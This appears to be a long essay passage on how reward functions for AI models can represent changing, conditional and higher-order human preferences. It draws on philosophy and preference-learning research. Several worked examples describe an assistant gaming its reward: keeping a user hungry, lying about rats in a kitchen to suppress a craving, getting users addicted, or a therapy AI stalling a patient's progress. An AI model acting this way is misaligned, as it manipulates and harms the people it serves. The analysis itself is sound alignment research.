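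Read literally, the natural shifts reward has the same flaw. It weights each possible version of Ana by how likely that version was under inaction, so the pizza still scores 1.5, its expected value at five, even after the assistant has learned that Ana isn't hungry.

Under real-time reward, the system does cancel the order, but it can also be rewarded for keeping her hungry. Real-time reward would also give no weight to Parfit's wish to save Venice once he stopped caring about the city, even though that wish was not conditional on his continuing to have it.

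Suppose a developer labels each desire by whether it is persistence-conditional, meaning that the person wants it satisfied only while she still has it. The assistant drops a persistence-conditional desire once the person no longer has it, and keeps counting any other. This settles Ana's case, because Ana at five and Ana at seven both want the assistant to cancel. They seemed to disagree only because the reward had left out her condition.

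Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so his desire is not persistence-conditional, and the assistant should keep counting it. But if the assistant counts only that desire, Derek stays a poet and scores every step at −10. Labeling the desire this way records what the younger Derek meant, but it doesn't settle how much his wish should weigh against the objections of the older Derek, who has to live as a poet.

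Parfit's original example is easier in one respect, because he never became a poet. From the age of seven until he was 24, he wanted to be one whatever he might later want. He then lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. He thought most people would find it hard to believe that this old desire gave him a strong reason to write poems now. If they are right, even a desire that was meant to apply whatever he later wanted can give him much less reason to act once it is gone.

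The labels also wouldn't distinguish Diana from Bob. A persistence condition matters only after the desire has ended, and Diana is tired and still wants to be left alone when the nudge arrives.

For Alice, the answer depends on why she changed her mind. She gave her first instruction because of her health problems. If her doctor tells her that they have gone, the instruction may lapse because its condition no longer holds, much as Ana's order does when her meeting is cancelled. That condition is about a circumstance, so the developer would need to record it separately from whether the desire is persistence-conditional.

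If her health has not improved, the first instruction still applies, and she meant it to hold even if she later made this kind of request. The later request may come from the temptation she foresaw, or she may have thought it over and decided she would rather enjoy her food and accept the risk. An assistant that always refuses treats a considered change of mind as a moment of weakness, while one that always complies makes the first instruction useless. To tell these cases apart, the assistant would need to know which of her desires she endorses on reflection.

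Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can express a preference about being influenced, but only indirectly, through the scores they give to actions. They suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one cognitive state to another. Alice could then say at the outset that losing her concern for her health would be bad in itself, no matter how satisfied it left her. But the later Alice could see the same change as a relief and score it highly, and the designer would again have to decide which Alice to follow.

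## How can preferences about one's own preferences enter a reward?

Alice and Ana both have higher-order preferences. Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, and Ana orders takeaway while wishing she did not want it. Philosophers and economists studied such preferences in the 1970s to explain what makes a will free and how people can act against their own interests out of commitment.

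### Wanting to want

In a 1971 article on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, recounts his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to know what a craving feels like. She wants to want the drug but does not want to take it. If she also wanted the craving to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He thought second-order volitions were essential to being a person.

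An assistant that ignored this distinction might get the psychologist her drug. The distinction also matters for Ana. She may wish only that her craving would fade, in which case she can still enjoy tonight's pizza. Or she may be more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants his craving not to determine what he does.

Richard Jeffrey brought preferences about one's own preferences into decision theory in 1974. Moutafakis (1987) explains in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences* that Jeffrey treated a preference as a proposition that a person can rank like any other. "Ana craves pizza" then has a desirability, just as "Ana eats pizza" does, and her wish not to crave pizza is a ranking of "no craving" above "craving".

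A later objection is that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences she already has. Suppose Ana expects to eat pizza, worth 1.5 to her, if she has the craving, and to cook, worth 0, if she does not. By her present tastes, she is better off with the craving because it leads to the dinner she values more. Her wish not to have the craving makes sense in Jeffrey's terms only if she gives the craving itself a value below −1.5.

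In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices. Developers use a reward model in much the same way when they fit one score to people's choices and then use it to decide what a system should do for them.

The economist John Harsanyi gave each person two preference orderings, one ethical and one subjective. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen thought this an advance but saw that it gives no basis for choosing between the two when they conflict. He proposed that people also rank the orderings themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Someone in that situation can rank a cooperative ordering above the selfish one they actually have.

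### Parfit's drug

Parfit used an imaginary drug to argue that creating a desire and then satisfying it need not do a person any good. In Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons*, he offers to inject you with the drug, and from then on you will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. He promises you ample supplies. The desire, the injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour.

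Some theories measure how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting frustrated ones. Suppose you are addicted and satisfy one craving a day, which adds 5, while your frustrated wish not to be addicted subtracts 2. By this measure, the addiction improves your life by 3 a day, or about 1,100 a year. An assistant that maximised this total would have an incentive to get you addicted.

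Parfit's answer was to count only "global" preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. You would prefer not to become addicted, and later you would prefer to stop. The morning cravings don't count separately because you have already considered them in forming the global preference. (Not every global preference is higher-order. Someone can prefer a long, quiet life to a short, exciting one without having a view about any of their desires.)

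In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood (2020) thinks the argument fails. A person can also consider a single morning's injection as a whole, so Parfit's definition does not clearly exclude the cravings. The case may also be impossible, because it requires someone to feel no pleasure from an injection that they want very strongly, know they are getting, and still want while it happens. On Parfit's own theory, an experience that someone wants while having it is pleasant. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the drug is like a morning coffee that someone has come to crave and can always get.

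You also wish not to be addicted, which the coffee drinker may not. Heathwood sees no reason why frustrating this weaker wish should outweigh satisfying the stronger cravings. He compares this to the case of someone whose severe religious upbringing left them with a preference against innocent pleasures. It would be best for them to lose that preference, but if they can't, they are better off enjoying the pleasures despite it.

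These objections concern how good your life would be after the injection, not whether anyone should give it to you. In Heathwood's own "Brand-New Life" example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for you, because it would satisfy far more of the desires you would have in it. He would still turn down the offer, and does not think refusing is irrational. An assistant rewarded only for how well people's lives go, as he measures it, would have a reason to give them the pill.

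### Three ways to score Ana's wish

Suppose Ana is craving pizza again. Her assistant can order a pizza, order one that comes with a discount code for next week, or help her cook. The table gives invented scores for each option, first by her current taste and then by the taste she would rather have.

| What the assistant does | Score by her present taste | Score by the taste she would rather have | Chance of a craving next Tuesday |
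|---|---|---|---|
| Orders pizza with the code | 2 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Orders pizza | 1.5 | 0 | 60% |
| Helps her cook | 0 | 1 | 50% |

An assistant that follows only her present taste orders the pizza with the code.

One way to include her wish, close to Jeffrey's approach, is to define the reward over her preferences as well as her dinner. For example, the reward could be the score by her present taste minus 3 times the chance of a craving next Tuesday. The pizza with the code then scores 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, the pizza alone 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, and cooking 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The assistant therefore orders the pizza without the code, as it would with any multiplier between about 1.7 and 15. With a smaller multiplier it would include the code, and with a larger one it would help her cook.

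On this approach, the wish matters only because the acts affect her future cravings. If all three acts left the chance at 60%, the penalty would take 1.8 off each score and the code would again score highest. Some philosophers think this is the right role for second-order preferences, which on their view bear on an action only if it helps to change or maintain a first-order preference.

The drawback is that the assistant gains by removing the craving in any way it can. If it orders tonight's pizza and then falsely tells Ana there are rats in the kitchen, the chance of a craving next week falls from 60% to 10% and the assistant's score rises by 1.5. Armstrong, whose work on indifference dealt with a similar incentive, observes that people resent a situation much more if someone manipulated them into it.

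Sen's approach would keep Ana's two tastes as separate rewards and rank them. If the assistant follows only the reward she ranks higher, it helps her cook, which scores 1, while the other options score 0.5 and 0. A developer could instead mix the two rewards, giving weight w to the taste she would rather have. Cooking then scores w and the pizza with the code scores 2 − 1.5w, so cooking wins only if w is above 0.8.

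At weights below 80%, the assistant always includes the code, because the code adds 0.5 by both tastes. It never orders the pizza alone, even though the code does the most to strengthen the craving Ana wants to lose. Her two tastes cover only dinner and savings, so the craving itself gets no score. The weights also depend on the scale of the two rewards. Doubling every score for the taste she would rather have would lower the threshold from 80% to 67%, and Ana has made no choices based on that taste that could determine its scale.

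A developer could also look for a single reward that Ana would endorse on reflection. This would be a version of the privileged reward, one of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives. What the assistant should do would then depend on what she concluded. She might realise that she wishes she disliked takeaway only because her father called it lazy, and drop the wish. The assistant should then include the code. If she decided instead that her cravings should not control her dinners, the assistant should help her cook.

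The assistant may have to guess which taste Ana would endorse. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she would endorse the taste she says she would rather have, and a 40% chance that she would endorse her present one. Then cooking has an expected score of 0.6 and the pizza with the code has 1.1. A mixture with w = 60% gives the same scores, but here the 60% is a probability, so the assistant can improve its estimate by asking her.

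### Preferences that don't fit a planner and a reward

Many methods for learning what people want model a person as a planner and a reward. The reward R scores outcomes, and the planner p turns R into behaviour, including the mistakes the person tends to make. Armstrong argues that preferences about preferences and about knowledge do not fit neatly into this model.

He describes a religious believer whose faith is mistaken. The believer wants to go on believing and flinches from sceptical arguments, but is sure that their deity would protect them from doubt if they ever looked into those arguments. This person has beliefs, preferences about their future beliefs, and beliefs about their future beliefs. If asked, they will say that they don't want to doubt their deity but do want to learn the truth, although in their case learning the truth would mean doubting. A modeller could explain the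 flinching as a reward for believing or as a fault in the planner. An assistant would shield the believer from sceptical arguments under the first explanation and present those arguments under the second.

Armstrong's other examples are that some people enjoy roller coasters for the feeling of danger while knowing they are safe, and that many care more about whether things are getting better or worse than about how good they are. He concludes that learning human values needs a more complex format, but he does not claim to know how complex.

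A reward that depends on the whole history can handle some of his examples. It can distinguish an improvement from a decline, or a free choice from a manipulated one, if the record shows which it was. The believer's case is harder, because even with a fuller record of what happened, a developer would not know which of the two answers to follow.

Armstrong suggests a way to combine the preferences when people hold on to beliefs and tastes in order to stay in a group, as they often do. Once a developer has identified the desire to belong, the preferences for those beliefs and tastes can count as means to it. An AI could then help the person stay in the group without changing their beliefs, or the person could decide that belonging is worth changing them.

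He also points out that many preferences about preferences are conditional. Someone may want to accept a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. Another person may want to keep a belief even against strong evidence, but to drop it if most of their friends do.

Ana's wish that she did not want takeaway may apply only while she is saving for a holiday. If so, the penalty of 3 should fall to 0 once she has the money, and the assistant should start including the discount code. Armstrong thinks a developer can easily write such a condition into the preference, and that whether to call the result conditional is often a matter of taste. The developer still has to know the condition, and Ana may never have put it into words.

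### Should the higher preference win?

If a second-order desire can overrule a first-order one, a third-order desire might overrule the second, and so on. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes this regress and Frankfurt's attempts to end it with ideas such as decisive commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction. Roughly, a person who is wholehearted about a desire doesn't need to consult a higher one. Peeters doubts that Frankfurt fully succeeded, partly because a person can commit wholeheartedly without having thought enough about the chance that they will need to change their mind.

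People rarely have long chains of such desires, so a developer could stop where the person has no further view. But adding even one level can reverse the answer. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche, wishing not to want such things, and then concluding that he should give up the wish because it was spoiling his fun.

Second-order desires can also conflict with each other. Ana may wish she did not want takeaway and also wish she worried less about food. Gary Watson, another critic of Frankfurt, argued that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so including them adds more competing desires without giving any of them special authority. One possible reply is that a desire's authority does not come from its level. Scanlon notes that desires may be truly part of us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires. Ana's wish not to want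 takeaway does seem to matter more if it is connected with her health and savings than if it is a passing thought. But this also makes her wish harder to write down, because the developer has to represent how her desires fit together.

The case of the religious upbringing shows that the higher preference should not always win. Parfit himself rejected the view that a desire can be ignored merely because the person would prefer not to have it. Defenders of higher-order preferences can answer that an aversion left over from childhood is not a considered judgement, and that only considered judgements should overrule other desires. This is a good answer, but it makes priority depend on how carefully the person has thought, and people can think carefully about first-order desires too.

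Careful thought does not guarantee coherence either. Parfit preferred fifty years of an extremely good life to an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. Heathwood asks him to compare the first life with one that lasts twice as long and is about 95% as good in each year. The longer life seems better, and so does a third that is twice as long again and slightly less good. Enough of these steps lead to the long, drab life that Parfit rejected. Someone who accepts every step and still prefers the first life to the last has global preferences that form a cycle. No reward that gives each life a number can represent them, so a developer would have to decide which of the person's considered preferences to override.

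The worry about paternalism is more practical. An assistant that refuses Ana's order for the sake of her wish overrules her current request. A reward that merely penalises the craving largely avoids this problem, because with a moderate penalty the assistant still orders the pizza and only leaves out the code. Ana could also decide when the assistant may refuse, though, like Alice, she might later ask it to forget the rule.

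The assistant may also have inferred the wish from other people's behaviour, without Ana ever stating it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, discusses an objection from Casey Doyle that people who let algorithms tell them what is in their minds give up the job of making up those minds. Such algorithms reason from what similar people do, but it is up to each person what to want. Brown replies that the objection applies only to people who defer to the algorithm without thinking. He describes Hao, a married man who has long known that he is bisexual. Hao's social media feed shows him so much LGBTQ+ content that he starts to ask what being bisexual means to him, a question he then answers himself. An assistant could likewise ask Ana whether she would like fewer takeaway offers, as long as it did not act as if she had already said yes.

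### What clicks leave out

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites, already face this problem on a large scale. Brown gives a simplified formula for how a platform might score a post:

value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait).

Suppose a pizza video has a 20% chance of a like, 10% of a comment and 5% of a share, an expected viewing time of 0.5 units, and a 10% chance of being clickbait. It scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 2. A cooking lesson has a 10% chance of a like, 5% of a comment and 5% of a share, an expected viewing time of 0.2 units, and no chance of being clickbait. It scores 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.55, so the platform shows Ana the pizza video first. The clickbait penalty reflects a judgement the platform makes for everyone, that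 people are better off without clickbait, but the formula has no term for Ana's own wish to think less about takeaway.

Brown argues that systems of this sort cannot track second-order preferences, because they rely mainly on behaviour that fits too many explanations. He imagines skipping one video and watching another for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it, or he may have hated it. It may just have caught his eye, in which case he may have no preference between the two, may think it a waste of time and prefer the first, or may think both a waste of time and want something else. Or he may not have been watching, because his spouse was talking to him. In all six cases, the system recommends more videos like the second.

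This is a philosophical argument, and it applies better to clicks and viewing times than to behaviour in general. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and they were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. A person who sets such a limit is acting on a view about their own later choices, which a click on a video does not reveal. Some behaviour can therefore provide evidence about higher-order preferences, if a platform lets people limit their own later choices.

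### Asking people what they would rather want

Brown thinks that a recommender designed to respect second-order preferences would almost certainly have to ask users about them. For example, platforms could survey users on whether they would like more varied content, then adjust what they show.

People's survey answers about their own preferences may rest on false beliefs about the system. In another of Brown's examples, Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sets out to see more of her progressive friends and less of her relatives. But she may be getting these recommendations because she lives in a part of London with many Muslim residents. If a survey asked Farah what she would like to change about herself, she might name a tendency she doesn't have. Brown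 therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices as well as ask about preferences.

People sometimes have no settled preference to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, participants could state a preference about one feature, such as the neckline or the material, or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation.

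Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who form preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had their full preferences from the start. That fell to 27.6% when it had to help them work out what they wanted over five turns of conversation, and no model got above 56% in that condition. The models often recommended the right item, but the shopper had not learned enough to recognise it.

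These are first-order preferences about clothes, films and books, but the difficulty should be greater for wishes about one's own desires, which people have less occasion to state. The simulation also assumes that each shopper has a target item from the start and never revises a preference once it has formed. It therefore can't show whether an agent's explanations help people discover what they want or lead them to want something new. That would be the main concern with Ana, because an assistant that asks whether she is happy with how often she orders takeaway may produce the wish by asking.

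Developers have begun to write reflective preferences into their standards for how assistants should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to users' deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate desires. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its assistant to assume that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking, while keeping in mind the goals they state. Anthropic's test requires the assistant to estimate what the particular user would endorse. OpenAI's default is easier to apply, but it attributes goals to users that they may not have. For example, a user who asks for help with a meal might have thought about learning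 to cook and decided against it.

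## Can choice data show which kind of preference produced a choice?

Someone who asks an assistant for help with a meal may want to learn to cook or may only want dinner. A longer record of their choices will sometimes show which. But some preferences lead to the same choices in the situations developers usually record, so more data from those situations cannot distinguish them.

### Pooling choices from different occasions

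Suppose a man asks a chatbot questions on his phone 70% of the time and at his desk 30% of the time. On his phone, a short answer is worth 1 unit more to him than a long one. At his desk, a long answer is worth 4 units more. If the log doesn't record where he was, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the overall chance that he picks the short answer as

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.517.

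A reward model fitted to these choices scores the short answer about 0.07 higher, so a system that maximises the score always gives short answers. But the long answer is worth more to him on average, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 units. He wants short answers on his phone and long ones at his desk. Compared with following that rule, always answering briefly is worth 1.2 units less to him per question on average, and always answering at length is worth 0.7 units less.

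*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, including who is choosing, the day of the week and random error. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that measures an option's average chance of winning against the other options.

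The Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but with more, the winner can depend on which other options are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that people always pick the better option in each context, so the man picks the short answer over the long one 70% of the time. Suppose the developers add two worse versions of the long answer, one padded and one full of typos. At his desk he still prefers both to the short answer. If the data cover every pair equally, the short answer beats each of the others 70% of the time. The original long answer beats the short one 30% of the time and the two worse versions every time, an average of about 77%. The reward model now ranks the original long answer first, although the man's preferences have not changed.

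The Borda ranking does match average utility when hidden context affects every option in the same way, as independent random error might. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average utility in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for people who choose with some randomness. The man's record shows why, since someone who always prefers short answers by 0.07 would also pick them 51.7% of the time, and for that person the short answer is better on average.

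Asking twice on the same occasion would help tell these two people apart. If each choice is an independent draw, the man's two choices would agree about 71% of the time, because his location stays the same, while the nearly indifferent person's would agree only 50% of the time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) therefore counts repeated comparisons separately from new contexts. It cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

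Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, which shows where hidden context may matter. They tested it on a dataset in which people had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each pair. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A different version of the new model, using a pessimistic score from the bottom of each range, did so 13.4% of the time.

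A developer could infer from a wide range of scores for Ana's pizza that something was missing from the record, but not whether it was her meeting, her appetite or a careless tap on the screen. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) prefer to make the context explicit and give it to the reward model.

### Levels that comparisons leave open

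Even a reward model that knows the context can't learn every score from comparisons. Let f(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt or situation x, and define a second reward as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x).

Both rewards predict the same choices, since f(x) cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that they also lead to the same best policy. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight τ, that policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

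π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ),

where π₀ is the model before this training. Adding f(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by exp(f(x)/τ). The probabilities must still sum to one, so this factor disappears.

The missing level is therefore harmless for a chatbot that gives one answer to a prompt it did not influence, but it can mislead a developer who compares scores between prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that average reward can't measure how difficult a prompt is unless the scores share reference points, because one could shift any prompt's average without changing the best policy.

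If an assistant can change the situation x, the level f(x) can change its best policy. Suppose x records whether Ana still wants her pizza. We can't learn f(x) from comparisons between dinners on the same evening, yet it determines how a lapsed desire scores relative to a current one, and therefore whether the assistant gains by keeping her hungry.

Some bonuses are harmless even over many steps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, discuss "potential shaping", which changes the reward to

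R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives each state a number, with zero for final states. Without discounting, an assistant might get 5 points when Ana becomes hungry and lose 5 when her hunger or the evening ends. It gains nothing overall by making her hungry. But if it got 5 points for every five minutes that she stayed hungry, it could collect 60 points between six and seven. Comparisons between dinners in a single state of appetite can't detect that bonus either.

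### Means that look like ends

Ana may choose pizza only because it will feed her daughter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health. A reward model that treats a pure means as an end also omits the condition that the person wants it only while it serves the end.

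Marklund and colleagues show how costly this can be in an example with three states. Waiting is worth 0, a stepping stone is worth −1 and the goal is worth M. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the stepping stone it can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to waiting. If it always moves on, its average reward per step is

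ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.97. If the reward model makes one mistake and scores the stepping stone at 5, going round the loop earns about 1.03 per step under the learned reward, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

A standard learning method can make a much larger mistake than this, like the one that stalled the player in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If two one-step clips start in the same state, people who look ahead will choose between them by the long-term value of the states where they end. The method treats this value as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward equals the long-term value plus a constant. In the numerical example, the learned reward is 99 points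 higher for the goal than for waiting and 97 points higher for the stepping stone than for waiting, and the agent can stay on the stepping stone forever.

The example goes so badly because the agent can't reach the goal often and can easily remain on the stepping stone. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with the same features, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may begin by asking a patient not to wash their hands for one minute, then gradually lengthen the time. An AI that learned to value each short success could keep repeating the one-minute exercise, since it would get no more reward once a cured patient left. Ana's dinner is less risky because the goal of feeding her daughter recurs every evening. Marklund and colleagues also say that their formal definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real settings, so how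 often the mistake leads to severe failures is still unknown.

### Goals and mistakes

Alice told her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, then asked for some anyway. Her request might be a mistake or a change of mind. In a model that divides a person into a planner and a reward, a mistake is a fault in the planner and a change of mind is a change in the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart without further assumptions.

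For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Ana's orders could come from good planning and a wish for pizza, from a dislike of pizza and a reliable habit of choosing what she likes least, or from a fixed routine and no preference at all. Watching her choose from new menus would not show which explanation is right, because each can predict every choice she would make.

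Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to lead a developer to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to this length, so "wants pizza and plans well" is about as simple as "dislikes pizza and plans perversely". The fixed routine is among the simplest explanations, because it needs only the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of Ana's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that this makes it more complex than the unrealistic ones.

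People do not seriously suspect each other of planning perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that observation alone can't supply. A developer can also add such assumptions. A very weak one rules out the possibility that Ana plans perversely, but telling realistic explanations apart requires stronger assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes are random and most common when two options are nearly equal. If Ana orders takeaway every week against her better judgement, her repeated lapses will look like a strong preference for takeaway under this model.

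### Watching later choices

Observing people's choices in the right situations resolves some of these ambiguities. Suppose Ana orders a pizza at five, and at seven her assistant offers to keep or cancel it. Three of the preferences that could explain her order would now lead to different choices.

| What Ana wants | Working late, appetite gone | Home, still fancies pizza | Working late, fancies pizza, daughter already fed |
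|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza if she works late | keep | cancel | keep |
| Pizza if she still fancies it | cancel | keep | keep |
| Her daughter fed by seven | keep | keep | cancel |

Even one such choice can be informative. If a useful pizza is worth 2 and an unwanted one −3, as before, we can compare how often Ana would cancel when she is working late with no appetite. She would cancel 12% of the time if her want depended on work, and 95% of the time if it depended on appetite. If the assistant thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, a cancellation would make appetite 8 times as likely as work. But if she has a 90% chance of working late and an independent 90% chance of keeping her appetite, she works late without an appetite on only 9% of evenings.

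An assistant could describe such evenings to her instead of waiting for them. *CRED* (2026) presents a method that samples several rewards a person might have, works out what a system would do under each, and asks the person to compare the results. It also designs new environments for these comparisons. An earlier paper on the method, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports tests in a grid world and on street-map navigation, in which the system learned rewards in fewer rounds than previous methods and did better in new environments. The method's "what if" questions are about which reward the person has now, not what they would want after a change of mind.

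Choices at five can also help if Ana's odds of working late vary. Let a be a pizza's value to her if she works late, and b its value if she goes home. If she is 90% sure of working late, her choices establish only that 0.9a + 0.1b = 1.5. The values 2 and −3 fit, but so do 4.375 and −24.375. At even odds, the first pair makes the pizza worth −0.5 and the second makes it worth −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when data fix only such averages, the learned reward may imply anything for actions whose odds have changed. A second set of choices, made at different odds, can remove the ambiguity. If Ana orders pizza 38% of the time when the odds are even, then 0.5a + 0.5b = −0.5, and only 2 and −3 fit both equations. This requires the assistant to know how likely Ana thinks she is to work late.

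Later choices are much less useful for telling whether a desire was conditional on its own persistence. One person might want Venice saved even if they later stop caring about it, while another wants it saved only as long as they care. If both stop caring, both may stop donating. Each would be acting on their current desires, so their choices wouldn't show whether the earlier desire was conditional.

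A choice made while the desire still exists can show whether the preference depends on that desire lasting. A donor who wants Venice saved whether or not he continues to want it has no reason to pay for the right to cancel future donations. He might even pay to give up that right, much as some people set limits on their own screen time. If Ana wants pizza only while she fancies it, she should value a right to cancel. With a 10% chance of losing her appetite and a loss of 3 from an unwanted pizza, that right is worth 0.3 to her. She would value it equally if she wanted pizza only because she was working late, so to tell the two apart, the assistant would have to offer separate rights to cancel, one for a change in her appetite and another for a change in her meeting.

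### Comparing different situations

The assistant could learn the value of a lapsed desire by asking Ana to compare an evening when she wants pizza and gets it with one when she has lost interest and doesn't get any. Suppose the first is worth 10 and she prefers it 73% of the time. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the values differ by 1, so the second is worth 9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps and empty stretches, determine the reward for every possible step. The proof assumes unlimited data and choices that follow the logistic formula exactly. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much two options differ in reward.

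A small amount of extra data can help. When people compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change any choice, but it can change whether a robot gains by finishing quickly or by delaying. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding 50 artificial comparisons chosen to correct for this made the learned behaviour better than random significantly more often.

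For language models, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested training reward models on comparisons between answers to different prompts, using two datasets and six base models. These reward models did better than those trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, though the gain shrank as the answers to each prompt became more varied. The experiments measured how well reward models judged answers, not whether they could recover the value of a lapsed desire.

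The comparisons also have to connect the right situations. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be compared only between items or features that are linked by similar training comparisons. If Ana was hungry in every comparison between evenings at home and evenings at work, no number of them would show how good or bad it is for her to lose her appetite. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for individual answers to set the overall level of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined.

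Comparisons between situations also assume that Ana can put them on one scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states this assumption for answers to different prompts, where it may be reasonable if the prompts differ by a word. It is less obviously reasonable for two states of mind. At five o'clock Ana is hungry, and an evening without an appetite may seem duller to her then than it will at seven. If she compares the two evenings again once her appetite has gone, she may give a different answer, and the developer would have to decide which answer to use.

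### Asking what should happen

The assistant could ask at five, "If you no longer fancy it at seven, should it still come?" If Ana says no, her desire for the meal is probably conditional on her still fancying it at seven. If she says yes because her daughter needs dinner, the assistant learns that losing her appetite doesn't matter, and why. Asking what to do if her daughter has already eaten would help show whether Ana wants the meal only as a means of feeding her.

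This question asks people for an instruction rather than a forecast, so their answers can be correct even when they mispredict what they will want. Suppose Ana thinks she is 90% likely to keep her appetite when the true figure is 60%. She expects a pizza that she can't cancel to be worth 1.5, but it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Her instruction to cancel if she loses interest is still correct. If cancelling is free and the assistant checks with her at seven, the order is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

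The objection is stronger when people have to imagine the later situation. Derek might say that he wants to be a poet even if it makes him miserable, with no idea how miserable he would be. The assistant can ask Ana again at seven, before the pizza leaves the oven, but asking Derek again after years of writing poetry would mostly show that the older Derek disagrees with the younger one.

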